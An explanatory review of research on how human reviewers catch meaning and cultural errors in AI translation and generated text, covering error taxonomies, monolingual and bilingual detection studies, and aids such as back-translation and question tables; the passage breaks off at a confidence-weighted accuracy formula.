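# Human review of AI translation and generation across cultures: who can catch cultural errors, and when

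## What is a cultural error, and what does it take to catch one?

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, either a dedicated system or a large language model, a general program that also answers questions and writes new text. Companies and public bodies use it to reach people whose language their staff do not speak. A reviewer (studies often say annotator or rater) may check a text before it goes out, or sometimes after. Many reviewers read only one of the two languages, and others read both but have never lived among the people who will read the text. What a reviewer can catch depends on the kind of mistake and on what the reviewer has to compare the text with.

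A translation turns a source text into a target text, and their languages are called the source and target languages. Researchers usually grade a translation on adequacy, which is how well it keeps the meaning of the source, and fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) points out that someone can judge fluency largely from the output alone, but may be unable to see an adequacy error without the source. For example, if the English translation of a lease has lost the word "not", the sentence may still be perfect English. Recent systems have made this problem more pressing because their fluent output can hide errors of meaning until someone compares it with the source.

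Evaluators have long scored adequacy and fluency separately. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), the Linguistic Data Consortium, a US supplier of language data, wrote a five-point scale for each for the annual MT workshops of the US standards institute NIST. Adequacy meant how much of the meaning of a human reference translation the machine version also expressed, so raters could judge it without reading the source. But two good translations can differ, so a departure from the reference need not be an error. According to *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), large evaluation campaigns soon replaced the scales with rankings, because raters had trouble telling a translation that keeps "most meaning" from one that keeps "much meaning". The same study describes bilingual raters judging adequacy and monolingual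 raters judging fluency.

### Errors of culture

A text can be grammatical and faithful to its source and still contain a cultural error, which is something that people of the culture concerned would judge false, out of place or inappropriate. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of errors in AI writing from the Korean university KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, opens with two examples. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character is at a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*. A story set in Indonesia describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though an Indonesian reader would associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither is a grammar mistake, and neither is a mistranslation, because a model writes such stories on request instead of translating them.

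A translation can also be accurate in meaning and still contain a cultural error. A wrong dose on a medicine leaflet is an error of meaning, and a careful bilingual can find it by comparing the texts. That comparison may not reveal a form of address that is too familiar for an elderly patient, because it may be a defensible translation of the English "you".

*JuICE* covers stories, creative ideas and how-to advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Five of its categories concern culture and two concern language. Checking a fact or a rule of grammar is enough to confirm a thin error, but recognizing a thick error takes interpretation.

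| Category | Thin or thick | What goes wrong | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A checkable fact about the culture is false | An Indonesian university appears with an undergraduate degree in environmental science that it does not offer |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Real elements clash in combination | Visitors to an educational garden make the snacks *klepon* and *lumpia*, while every other activity is farming or gardening |
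| Cultural specificity error | Thick | The text draws a concept too broadly or too narrowly, or merges regional variants | "Religious activities" in Indonesia become a synonym for *pengajian*, Islamic study |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | The text mishandles symbolic or emotional weight | The scent of jasmine is a harbinger of peace |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | Context that the text cannot do without is absent | A list of Indonesia's minority religions leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism |
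| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | Grammar, spelling or vocabulary is wrong, or the text is in the wrong language | Soy milk goes by a name that properly refers to the soybean |
| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Tone or register is off | Korean readers get the English cheer "Nailed it!", where a Korean word for "pass" would encourage them more |

Purely logical slips, such as a candidate who brings a "watch sticker" to an exam to keep time, have a category of their own.

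The line between thin and thick is not always clear. The missing religions count as thick, yet anyone could verify the omission, since the Indonesian government officially recognises six. When people sorted a sample of the errors into these categories, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Even the jasmine has two explanations in the benchmark. One is mainly about funerals and ceremonies, while in the other a sudden smell of jasmine signals a spirit nearby and so evokes spookiness or reverence. A practical way to tell thin from thick is to ask whether a reference book could settle a disagreement about the passage, or whether it would take a conversation with people who live there.

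### Where the word "thick" comes from

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the terms "thin description" and "thick description", and Geertz (1973) brought them into anthropology in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Ryle imagined two boys who each contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. The thin description, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", is true of all three. A thick description explains what the movement means to people who share the code. Geertz thought that culture is made of such shared meanings and that studying it is closer to literary criticism than to deciphering.

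Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They held workshops with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, who discussed AI images made from prompts they had written about their own surroundings. *JuICE* adapted its five cultural categories from what these participants looked for. Some judgments needed little local knowledge, such as whether an image correctly showed the Lotus Tower in Colombo. Others depended on having been to the place. One Pakistani participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and these looked as if they had come for a picnic. Several people were sure that an image was wrong but could not explain why beyond "there's a vibe". Participants also expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, though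 the study did not test this. The study dealt with images and leaves open how the approach should change for text.

### Culture is not a list of facts

A set of categories can easily become a checklist, and many people who study culture would object to one. Geertz thought that studying culture by "turning it into traits and counting it" was a way to avoid interpreting it. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make this objection to current AI research in detail in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They surveyed 57 papers on language technology and culture from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality to separate one culture from another. In 28%, the researchers conceded that their stand-in for culture was too coarse to capture differences within a group.

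Zhou and colleagues also criticize databases of cultural knowledge that researchers mine from the internet, in which each entry has roughly the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Saying "pop" for a fizzy drink may reveal that a speaker comes from the American Midwest. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is separate from the habit itself and can persist after the habit has died out. Online talk about a culture consists of such beliefs, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that a database built from it records the stereotypes of the people who wrote the posts. It also leaves out whatever nobody thinks to mention. A reviewer who looks up a custom in such a database may replace the model's stereotype with somebody else's.

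The objection has little force against thin errors, since a university either offers a degree or does not. It does apply to the definition of a cultural error, because "people of the culture concerned" do not all agree. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant defended images of women in traditional dress as true to the culture, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from "a modern society". A participant from Skardu described celebrating the holiday of Nauroz with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses; another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. *JuICE* has a similar limitation, because its annotators came largely from university circles and their judgments may become outdated. Still, people disagree about borderline cases, not about everything. Every native speaker who checked the 7,470 errors in the benchmark accepted them as errors,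 and about two in five of those errors are thick.

Zhou and colleagues recommend localisation, which means specifying the application and the audience before asking what would be appropriate. They suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. The same approach helps reviewers, who often can't say whether something is wrong until they know who it is for and how it will be used.

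### Where translation goes wrong most

Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Be My Cheese?*, gave seven language models five English marketing emails to translate for use in 15 named locales, from Egypt to Taiwan. Five native speakers living in each place scored the results from 0 to 3. Whole emails averaged 1.68, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 2.10. The raters also scored 25 short passages that carried cultural weight:

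| Type of passage | Number of passages | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday references | 4 | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts (such as "koozies" or "zero-waste") | 13 | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | 1.45 |

Models also left idioms in English more often than anything else. The type of passage predicted the score better than the model or language did. But the emails contained only four puns and four idioms, so the results depend a lot on which ones they were, and the gap between those two types was not statistically significant. Raters also agreed less about figurative language. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher. The ranking of passage types seems more likely to last than the scores, because a pun depends on a coincidence of sound or spelling that the target language seldom shares.

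*From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how such passages fail. It presents CulT-Eval, a benchmark of 7,959 Chinese–English items drawn from literature, film subtitles, news and official publicity, and distinguishes seven outcomes. One of its sample expressions is the Chinese saying about three cobblers, which means that ordinary people who pool their wits can match a master strategist. The example translations here are invented. A translation may drop the saying (omission), or keep the cobblers but lose the point (literalisation). It may flatten the saying to "teamwork helps" (neutralisation), or replace it with "many hands make light work", which is about labour, not wits (mis-substitution). It may also add a lecture on Chinese history (over-interpretation). The other two outcomes are choosing the wrong sense of an expression and shifting its politeness or social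 tone.

Most of these errors still produce an English sentence that reads well, so they mislead automatic scoring as easily as they would a hurried reader. Han and colleagues compared standard translation metrics with human judgments of whether the cultural expression had come through. BLEU, a widely used word-overlap score, had a correlation of 30 with those judgments, on a scale where 100 is perfect. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, reached 44.5. In one pair of examples, COMET gave 0.83 to a translation people rejected and 0.64 to one they accepted. Han and colleagues' own metric, which gives a language model a written explanation of each expression, reached 68.

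### Noticing, judging, acting

To catch an error, a reviewer has to notice that something may be off, judge whether it is, and then act by correcting the text, holding it back or asking someone better placed. Each step can fail on its own. An American editor who reads the jasmine story will probably notice nothing, since jasmine smells pleasant to her too. An editor who has heard that flowers carry meanings in Indonesia might question the word but wrongly decide it is fine. An Indonesian colleague might find the scene eerie at once, struggle to say why, and let it through because the deadline is close. Missing context is hard even to notice, because no word on the page points to it.

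Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, or wrong advice about an output. The advice may come from another program, such as one that scores translations or a second model acting as judge. Over-reliance is hard for an outsider to distinguish from a proper check because both end with an approved text.

Recall and precision measure a reviewer's performance. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flags that are real errors. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of which are faulty, and flags 12 faulty outputs and 8 sound ones. Her recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her precision is also 60%, because 12 of her 20 flags are correct. The 80 outputs she approved still include 8 faulty ones, so an approved output has a 10% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% without review.

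Neither precision nor recall means much without the other. If 20 of 100 outputs contain errors, a reviewer who flags all 100 has perfect recall but a precision of 20%, and saves nobody any work. The share of correct verdicts is an even worse measure, because a reviewer who flags nothing would judge 80 outputs correctly and catch no errors.

Both figures also assume that someone knows which 20 outputs are faulty. People can often check for thin errors in a reference book, but identifying thick ones depends on other people's judgment. *JuICE* keeps an error only if all its human validators agree, so finding a real error that the validators missed lowers a reviewer's precision.

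### What each reviewer can compare

An insider is a reviewer who has lived in the culture that an output concerns, and an outsider is one who has not, regardless of which languages either reads. Geertz quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein on visitors who have fully mastered a strange country's language and still do not understand its people: "We cannot find our feet with them." An Indonesian who knows no English cannot tell whether a translation from English has dropped a sentence, but may well catch the jasmine that a fluent foreigner approves. When a model has written a text from scratch, there is no source to consult, so readers can only compare the text with life as they know it.

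| Reviewer | Comparison he or she is able to make | Errors within reach, in principle | Errors likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source reader (reads only the source language) | None between the two texts; can only inspect the source | Puns, idioms and other passages likely to cause trouble | Anything wrong in the output itself |
| Target reader (reads only the target language) | The output against the norms of the language and, for an insider, against life in the culture | Clumsy wording; for an insider, thick errors as well | Lost or altered meaning in a sentence that reads well |
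| Fluent outsider (reads both languages, has not lived in the culture) | Source against target, and the output against reference works | Errors of meaning, faulty grammar, false facts | Connotation, social fit, missing context |
| Bilingual insider (reads both languages, has lived in the culture) | Source against target, and the output against life in the culture | Errors of meaning, thin errors and thick errors | Customs of another region, generation or class |

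## Can someone who reads only one of the two languages tell that a translation is wrong?

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not translators. It also cites a survey in which a third of 2,520 British public service professionals had used machine translation at work, mostly without formal training. Many such users read only one of the two languages. A housing officer who pastes a tenant's letter into a translation app is a target reader, and she becomes a source reader when she replies through the same app.

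Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether people can detect translation errors without using the source text. In one, museum visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice that English translations from Spanish were faulty, even when the English was plainly odd. In the other, translators worked with the source text hidden, and about 98% of the errors they reported were detectable without it. Both studies concern errors of meaning and language, and neither used planted cultural errors.

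### A lost item in a museum

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran their experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message with an English translation and said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the message, rated their confidence, and learned whether their choice was right.

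The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained errors, and each visitor saw only one of three types:

- **Fluency error, no effect on the choice.** "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", where the Spanish has "books".
- **Adequacy error, no effect on the choice.** "Take it to the third floor", where the Spanish means "I went up to the third floor".
- **Adequacy error that points to the wrong picture.** "I saw history come to life", where the Spanish means "a story". One picture showed an illuminated open book, and the other a screen with a historical speech.

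The results depended on how much Spanish the visitors said they knew.

| Spanish | Visitors | Faulty translations they rated as worse than correct ones | Did misleading errors make them choose the wrong picture more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None of the three types | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Yes |
| High | 36 | All three types | No |

The results in the last column are unsurprising for people who don't know Spanish. They had only the English, had to pick one of two pictures, and could not ask for a second translation. Given those limits, anyone who reads "history" will sensibly pick the picture of the historical speech.

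The ratings are harder to explain, because nobody needs Spanish to see that "children's bros" is wrong. When Xiao and colleagues tested their material beforehand, people who read only the English noticed the fluency errors. Unlike those readers, who were judging the English, the museum visitors were judging a translation from a language they could not read, so they may have blamed the odd wording on the original message or its writer. Carpuat and colleagues describe something similar in translated conversations, where people confuse the software's mistakes with the other speaker's.

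The group without Spanish was also small. Its 63 visitors were split over three conditions, about 21 for each type of error, and each saw two faulty translations. Some may well have noticed something without the difference reaching statistical significance. The result is good evidence that such readers are unreliable, but weaker evidence that they notice nothing at all.

Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the type of error did not measurably affect their confidence. People who had been misled were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison did not help those without good Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish over-relied on the translations mainly because they did not know what else to do, not because they were sure the translations were right.

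At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the tool again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 after adequacy errors that did no damage, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after fluency errors. The differences are small, and the last two averages are not reliably different. Visitors were about as willing to use the tool again after a harmless slip in the English as after an error that sent them to the wrong picture.

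### Translators with the source hidden

In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) asked four professional translators at eBay, all native speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, to evaluate machine translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages. Microsoft and DeepL software had translated the texts from English in February 2024. The translators first marked errors and gave ratings after reading only the Portuguese, with the whole document available to them. A week later they repeated the task with the English alongside.

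The translators' average results were close with and without the source text. For 41 sentences from Microsoft's system, they marked 24 errors each on average without the source and 29 with it, and their ratings averaged 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5. On a second set of 83 sentences, they compared Microsoft's translations with DeepL's and preferred DeepL's in both rounds.

Picinini and Castilho then judged that 325 of the 333 reported errors could be spotted from the Portuguese alone. One system had translated the "wall" in the Great Wall of China with three different Portuguese words, including the one for the wall of a room. In another error, an eBay "guest" became a *hóspede*, a guest at a hotel.

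The Portuguese still made sense in the remaining eight errors, six of which were major. In one, a steep mountain ridge became an "incredible" one. In another, a help page said that people can usually buy cheaper items without an account, but the translation left out the next sentence, which said that bidding in an auction requires one.

The figure of 98% describes what someone could have detected, and the sorting took place after the errors were known. It is much easier to see that a word gives itself away once somebody has pointed to it. What each translator marked in Microsoft's output looks less reassuring:

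| Translator | 41 sentences: without source | 41 sentences: with source | 83 sentences: without source | 83 sentences: with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 29 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 | 28 | 36 |
| 4 | 46 | 48 | 71 | 81 |

On the first set, the third translator marked 6 errors without the source and 17 with it, so at least 11 of the 17, about two thirds, were new. On the longer set, the second translator marked 29 errors without the source and only 13 with it. At least 16 of the original marks disappeared, either because the translator saw from the English that the Portuguese was acceptable or because the translator was less thorough the second time. The average for that set was 43 in both rounds, so it does not show individual changes like this one.

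It is also hard to say how much of the difference came from seeing the English source text. The round without it always came first, so the translators were already on their second reading when they saw the English. With only four translators and 124 sentences in one language pair, one strict or lenient translator can shift every average. Without the source, the four translators' counts for the same 41 sentences ranged from 6 to 46.

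People who read only the target language can probably still tell a company which of two systems is better, because their individual misses and false alarms partly cancel out. This doesn't help a reviewer who has to approve a single help page, because an accurate average rating won't show that the page is missing its sentence about auctions.

### Hiding the source from someone who can read it

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the eBay translators knew English well. They also worked for the company whose help pages they were reading. A Portuguese speaker who knows English can see *hóspede* (a hotel guest) on a shopping site and guess at once that the original said "guest". Someone who doesn't know English can see that the word is out of place, but will have more trouble working out what the sentence was supposed to mean. Picinini and Castilho withheld the source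 text, but the translators could still use their knowledge of English. The most similar group in the museum study, visitors with high Spanish proficiency, also noticed every type of error.

The tasks also differed. The translators had instructions to mark every error, and they had a whole document, so they could compare sentences and notice, for example, that the name of a wall kept changing. The museum visitors were trying to find a lost item and read one line at a time. "I saw history come to life" is a good sentence on its own, and the visitors had no surrounding text that could have shown it was wrong.

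Xiao and colleagues also designed some of their errors to mislead, while the translators worked with mistakes that two commercial systems had made on their own, many of them clumsy. A high detection rate on clumsy output is weak evidence of how well people would do when all the errors are well hidden.

Neither study asked people who really read only the target language to find the errors in a full document. Older research comes closer to that test.

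### When the output was rough

Researchers have experimented since at least 2005 with monolingual post-editing, in which a person who cannot read the source corrects the machine's translation. Carpuat and colleagues summarize work from 2010 in which such editors could interpret and revise machine translations if they had background knowledge or a choice of possible translations. Picinini and Castilho report a 2014 result from Lane Schwartz, in which an expert in the subject of the texts confidently corrected 87% of the sentences from the target language alone. A bilingual check found 96% of those corrections appropriate, which is about 84% of all sentences.

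The expert's knowledge of the subject made up for not knowing the source language. An engineer who reads that a pump "drinks" oil knows what the original must have said. The remaining 4% of corrections are more worrying than the sentences the expert left alone, because a confident correction makes a sentence look finished.

These experiments also date from a time when MT was often awkward to read. The editors could tell where the errors were because the sentence was garbled there.

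### Why readers trust fluent text

Carpuat and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which errors of fluency or readability lowered readers' trust more than errors of meaning did, although errors of meaning are more likely to mislead someone who acts on the text. Part of the explanation is what psychologists call processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. People tend to judge text that is easy to process as more credible and better, whatever it says.

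Fluency was a reasonable cue to accuracy when awkward sentences and wrong ones were usually the same, but it becomes less useful as systems improve. In an invented example, a reviewer flags every awkward sentence and approves every smooth one. An old system gets 30 sentences in 100 wrong, and 24 of those are awkward. The reviewer catches those 24, a recall of 80%, and the share of wrong sentences falls from 30% before review to about 8% among those she approves. A newer system gets only 5 in 100 wrong, and one of those is awkward. Her recall is now 20%, and review lowers the share of wrong sentences only from 5% to about 4%. Translations can therefore become safer overall while this kind of review stops contributing much. The reviewer probably wouldn't notice the change, because she still flags every awkward sentence she sees.

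Even readers who understand both texts can judge a translation by how easy it is to read. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, told 306 English speakers that software had translated English texts into Chinese and back. In fact, ChatGPT had paraphrased the texts to make them easy to read, and for some participants a researcher had then restored content lost in the paraphrase. All participants saw the original English next to the supposed translation and rated the translation's quality from 1 to 7.

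With simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version above the easier one, 5.85 to 5.27. With passages from a nineteenth-century translation of the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the two versions scored 5.23 and 5.21, even though the easier one kept far less of the original. Its content-word overlap with the source was 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the faithful version, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, because participants could see the source but their ratings did not reflect what was missing. The study used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions at different times, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some participants may also have valued readability more than completeness in the Marcus Aurelius passages.

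Practice does not seem to solve the problem for people who lack the source language. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people heard French recordings and read English translations by Whisper, a widely used speech translation system. They could accept each sentence or give up points for a professional translation, and they lost points if an error they had accepted led a question-answering program to the wrong answer. Over 16 passages, participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing which sentences to replace. Those with only basic French did not, and they tended to request more replacements to be safe, which means they could not tell the good sentences from the bad. Participants in general responded most to sentences that looked incomplete or unnatural. The basic group had only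 13 people, and some had extra aids, so this result needs repeating.

Some users test a translator on something they can check. On the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, people gave the built-in translation feature symbolic inputs to decode. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) warns that success with these may lead users to expect equally good translations of ordinary language, and that people who don't know the language may accept the output by default. The paper did not measure this, but the reasoning is plausible, since a translator can decode symbols perfectly and still miss the tone of a comment.

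AI translations now read fluently over whole chapters. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by AI agents. The readers saw excerpts of about 8,000 words, without the source text. They identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons, close to what guessing would produce. Some relied on supposed giveaways such as dashes, or assumed that AI would not swear.

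When these readers compared short passages side by side, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgments. But they also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, and preferring one version does not show whether either is accurate. Reviewers also normally have only one version. When readers saw a single translation, they were moderately to strongly willing to continue reading in 54% of cases for AI translations and 66% for human ones.

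### What this means for cultural errors

Nobody seems to have planted cultural errors in translations yet and asked monolingual readers to find them without help. Several similar studies from 2026 answer parts of the question.

*ExCAM* (2026) presents a method for scoring cultural awareness automatically. It used software to plant cultural errors in texts that were considered culturally correct, and annotators judged whether the changes had really introduced errors. The annotators saw the original next to the altered version, with the changes highlighted, and could look things up online. This is a good way to check the planted errors, but it doesn't test whether the annotators would have noticed them unaided.

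Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, tested a subtler cultural mismatch, in AI drafting rather than translation. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write emails in their own language to a boss. Each person wrote one without help, one with a direct AI draft and one with an AI draft full of apologies and indirect phrasing. Participants could edit or ignore the drafts. Their emails moved towards the style of the draft, especially when that style clashed with their own culture's habits. Japanese writers shifted most with the direct draft, and Americans with the apologetic one.

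Part of that difference may arise even if people edit mismatched drafts just as carefully. A Japanese writer who already apologizes a lot hardly changes her style by keeping half of an apologetic draft, but changes it considerably by keeping half of a blunt one. Still, insiders sent emails to a superior that were further from their usual norms, in a language they read perfectly. Sakai and colleagues recorded what people wrote, which isn't enough to tell whether they missed the problem or noticed it and decided that the draft would do.

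Readers who judge by fluency can underrate a culturally careful translation. Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, collected ratings of Japanese translations of passages from the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. The AI versions contained the models' own errors, not planted ones. Only native Japanese speakers scored how naturally the text read. Graduate students gave the published human translation 3.70 out of 5, lower than some of the AI versions, while professors gave it 4.52. In interviews, the students said they had looked mainly for smooth, easy reading, while the professors had considered whether the style suited an old novel. Wang and Di treat this as a tension between accessibility and authenticity, so the students were not simply wrong, but a reviewer with their priorities would tend to approve a version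 that is too colloquial for the book.

Someone who reads only the target language is least likely to catch errors that remove something, such as the omissions in the CulT-Eval benchmark of Han and colleagues. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, found losses of this kind in current models' subtitles for five Soviet comedies. In one film, a kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a mock-menacing rhyming couplet that Russians still quote to present themselves as formidable. Without help, the models almost always translated it accurately but lost the rhyme. In Claude Opus 5.5's version, the wolf says, "I know a thing or two about piglets." An English viewer might find that mildly funny and would have no reason to suspect that a famous line had lost its effect.

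A source reader who knows the culture can at least point to such lines in advance. In online polls, between 264 and 530 Russian speakers per film picked out the most quotable lines by naming their favourites, without seeing a translation. Standard software for estimating how hard a text is to translate did not find these lines, and models that searched the web found most but not all of them. Given the information that the wolf's couplet was a famous quotation, the current models mostly made it rhyme. Zamaraeva and colleagues got even better translations by adding a short explanation, approved by a human expert, of why each line mattered. A source reader could supply much of this information before translation, but she needs a reader of the other language or an aid such as back-translation to judge the result.

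## Do back-translation and other aids let such a reviewer catch errors?

Source readers cannot read a translation app's output, so many translate it back into their own language to check it. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025), in *Translation in the Hands of Many*, describe this back-translation as common among lay users, who often do it by hand because apps lack a feature for it. They add that its soundness is still in dispute.

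Researchers have also tested quality estimation scores, error highlights, explanations written by a language model, and tables of questions and answers. The main experiments all concern errors of meaning, so the evidence on whether the aids help catch cultural errors comes from worked examples and long experience with survey questionnaires.

### What each aid puts in front of the reviewer

In this invented example, the English source is "Wash your hands for 20 seconds before eating". The Spanish translation, "Lávese las manos durante 20 segundos después de comer", changes "before" to "after".

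| Aid | How it works | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation score | Software trained on human ratings reads both texts and predicts a rating | 0.58, or a label such as "keeps most of the meaning" |
| Error highlights | Similar software marks the target words that are probably wrong | The Spanish word "después" in the colour for a critical error |
| Model-written explanation | A language model reads both texts and writes a short assessment | "Mostly accurate, but the Spanish tells people to wash after eating" |
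| Back-translation | MT turns the target text back into the source language | "Wash your hands for 20 seconds after eating" |
| Question table | A language model answers questions about the message, first from the source and then from the back-translation | "When should you wash your hands?" Before eating / After eating |

Scores and highlights are hard to use for a reviewer who reads only the source language. Savoldi and colleagues note that lay people find numeric scores hard to interpret. A highlight points to a word the reviewer doesn't know. She can easily read an explanation, but she has to take it on trust. Back-translations and question tables give her two things in her own language to compare.

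The question tables come from a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) presented in *AskQE*. It has five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) lists the separate facts in the source sentence.
2. A classifier checks each fact against the sentence and discards any that contradict it. About three facts per sentence survive.
3. A second model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts.
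4. The same model answers every question twice, once from the source sentence and once from the back-translation.
5. A program compares each pair of answers. A mismatch points to a possible error.

For a sentence about the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the questions are what happened on that date and who made the declaration. The reviewer can check the table, or the program can average the similarity of the answers into a single score.

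Ki and colleagues tested the score on eight kinds of planted error in translations from English into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. Five were minor: a misspelling, a changed word order, a synonym, a stronger or weaker adjective, and a harmless addition. The three critical kinds were an omission, an altered meaning, and an addition that introduced something new. The score averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings, where 1 means the two answers use the same words. It therefore separates serious errors from trivial ones reasonably well. But even when the only error was a misspelling, about a third of the answers did not match exactly, so a mismatch justifies a second look but doesn't prove there is an error.

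The method also relies on the back-translation reflecting errors in the translation. Ki and colleagues expected that a good MT system would rarely mask an error when translating back. At worst, they thought, it would add errors of its own and make the reviewer too cautious.

### Twenty messages for a Spanish-speaking neighbour

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested whether such aids change people's decisions. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and 72 remained after one failed the attention checks. Each participant read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. For each translation, they decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual's review first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same translation again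 with one of four aids, which stayed the same for that participant throughout. The study did not include bare quality scores among the aids.

Five bilingual annotators judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten unsafe. Five of the safe translations had no errors, and the other five had a minor error. Nine of the unsafe translations had a critical error, and the tenth had a changed intensifier, as when "small" becomes "very small". The annotators agreed only moderately on a larger pool of 40 sentences, and Ki and colleagues kept those with high agreement, so everyday translations would probably include more doubtful cases.

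| Aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, on safe translations | After, on unsafe translations | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 0.753 | 0.546 | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 0.805 | 0.622 | 7.2% |
| Question table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.848 | 0.687 | 7.8% |

Question tables gave the highest accuracy, but the people who used them had also started highest. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation, 5.9 for explanations and 5.4 for highlights. The improvement from highlights was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in final accuracy between question tables and back-translation. With only 18 people per aid, the study is too small to rank those two. Back-translation also needs much less computing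 power. It takes one request to an ordinary translation service, while the tables needed a large language model running on eight graphics processors.

Every participant had an aid for the second judgment, so there was no comparison group that judged twice without one. Some of the improvement may come from thinking again, but that is unlikely to explain why back-translation and question tables helped about twice as much as the other aids.

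The last column shows over-reliance, which Ki and colleagues measured as the share of all judgments that went from right to wrong after the person saw the aid. Explanations led to the most over-reliance. For translations that were safe to share, participants who saw explanations changed 31 judgments from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right. Participants nevertheless rated explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as back-translation and question tables. One wrote, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish," but a reviewer who doesn't know the language has no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

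These explanations came from Llama 3 70B, and newer models would probably write better ones. But AI reviewers can also flag errors that aren't there. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) used GPT-5.2 to look for mistakes in the reasoning a small model wrote out while translating. Bilinguals upheld 93% of the objections for Urdu, where almost every translation contained a major error, but only half for Spanish, where 24 of 30 translations had none. Bao and Carpuat also found that correcting the reasoning often left the translation's errors in place. So a model's explanation of its choices is a poor guide to whether its translation is right.

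### Confirming good translations is easier than catching bad ones

Without an aid, participants judged 73% of the safe translations correctly but only 51% of the unsafe ones, which is about chance. Question tables raised accuracy on the unsafe translations more than any other aid, but only to 69%.

The aids failed to correct people's wrong judgments more often than they misled people. Depending on the aid, between 15% and 26% of all judgments were wrong before participants saw it and stayed wrong afterward. In most of these cases, the participant had already decided to share an unsafe translation, and a slightly different English sentence may not be enough to reverse that decision.

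Ki and colleagues also calculated confidence-weighted accuracy, which counts a confident mistake as worse than a hesitant one:

CWA = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × (cᵢ / 5)

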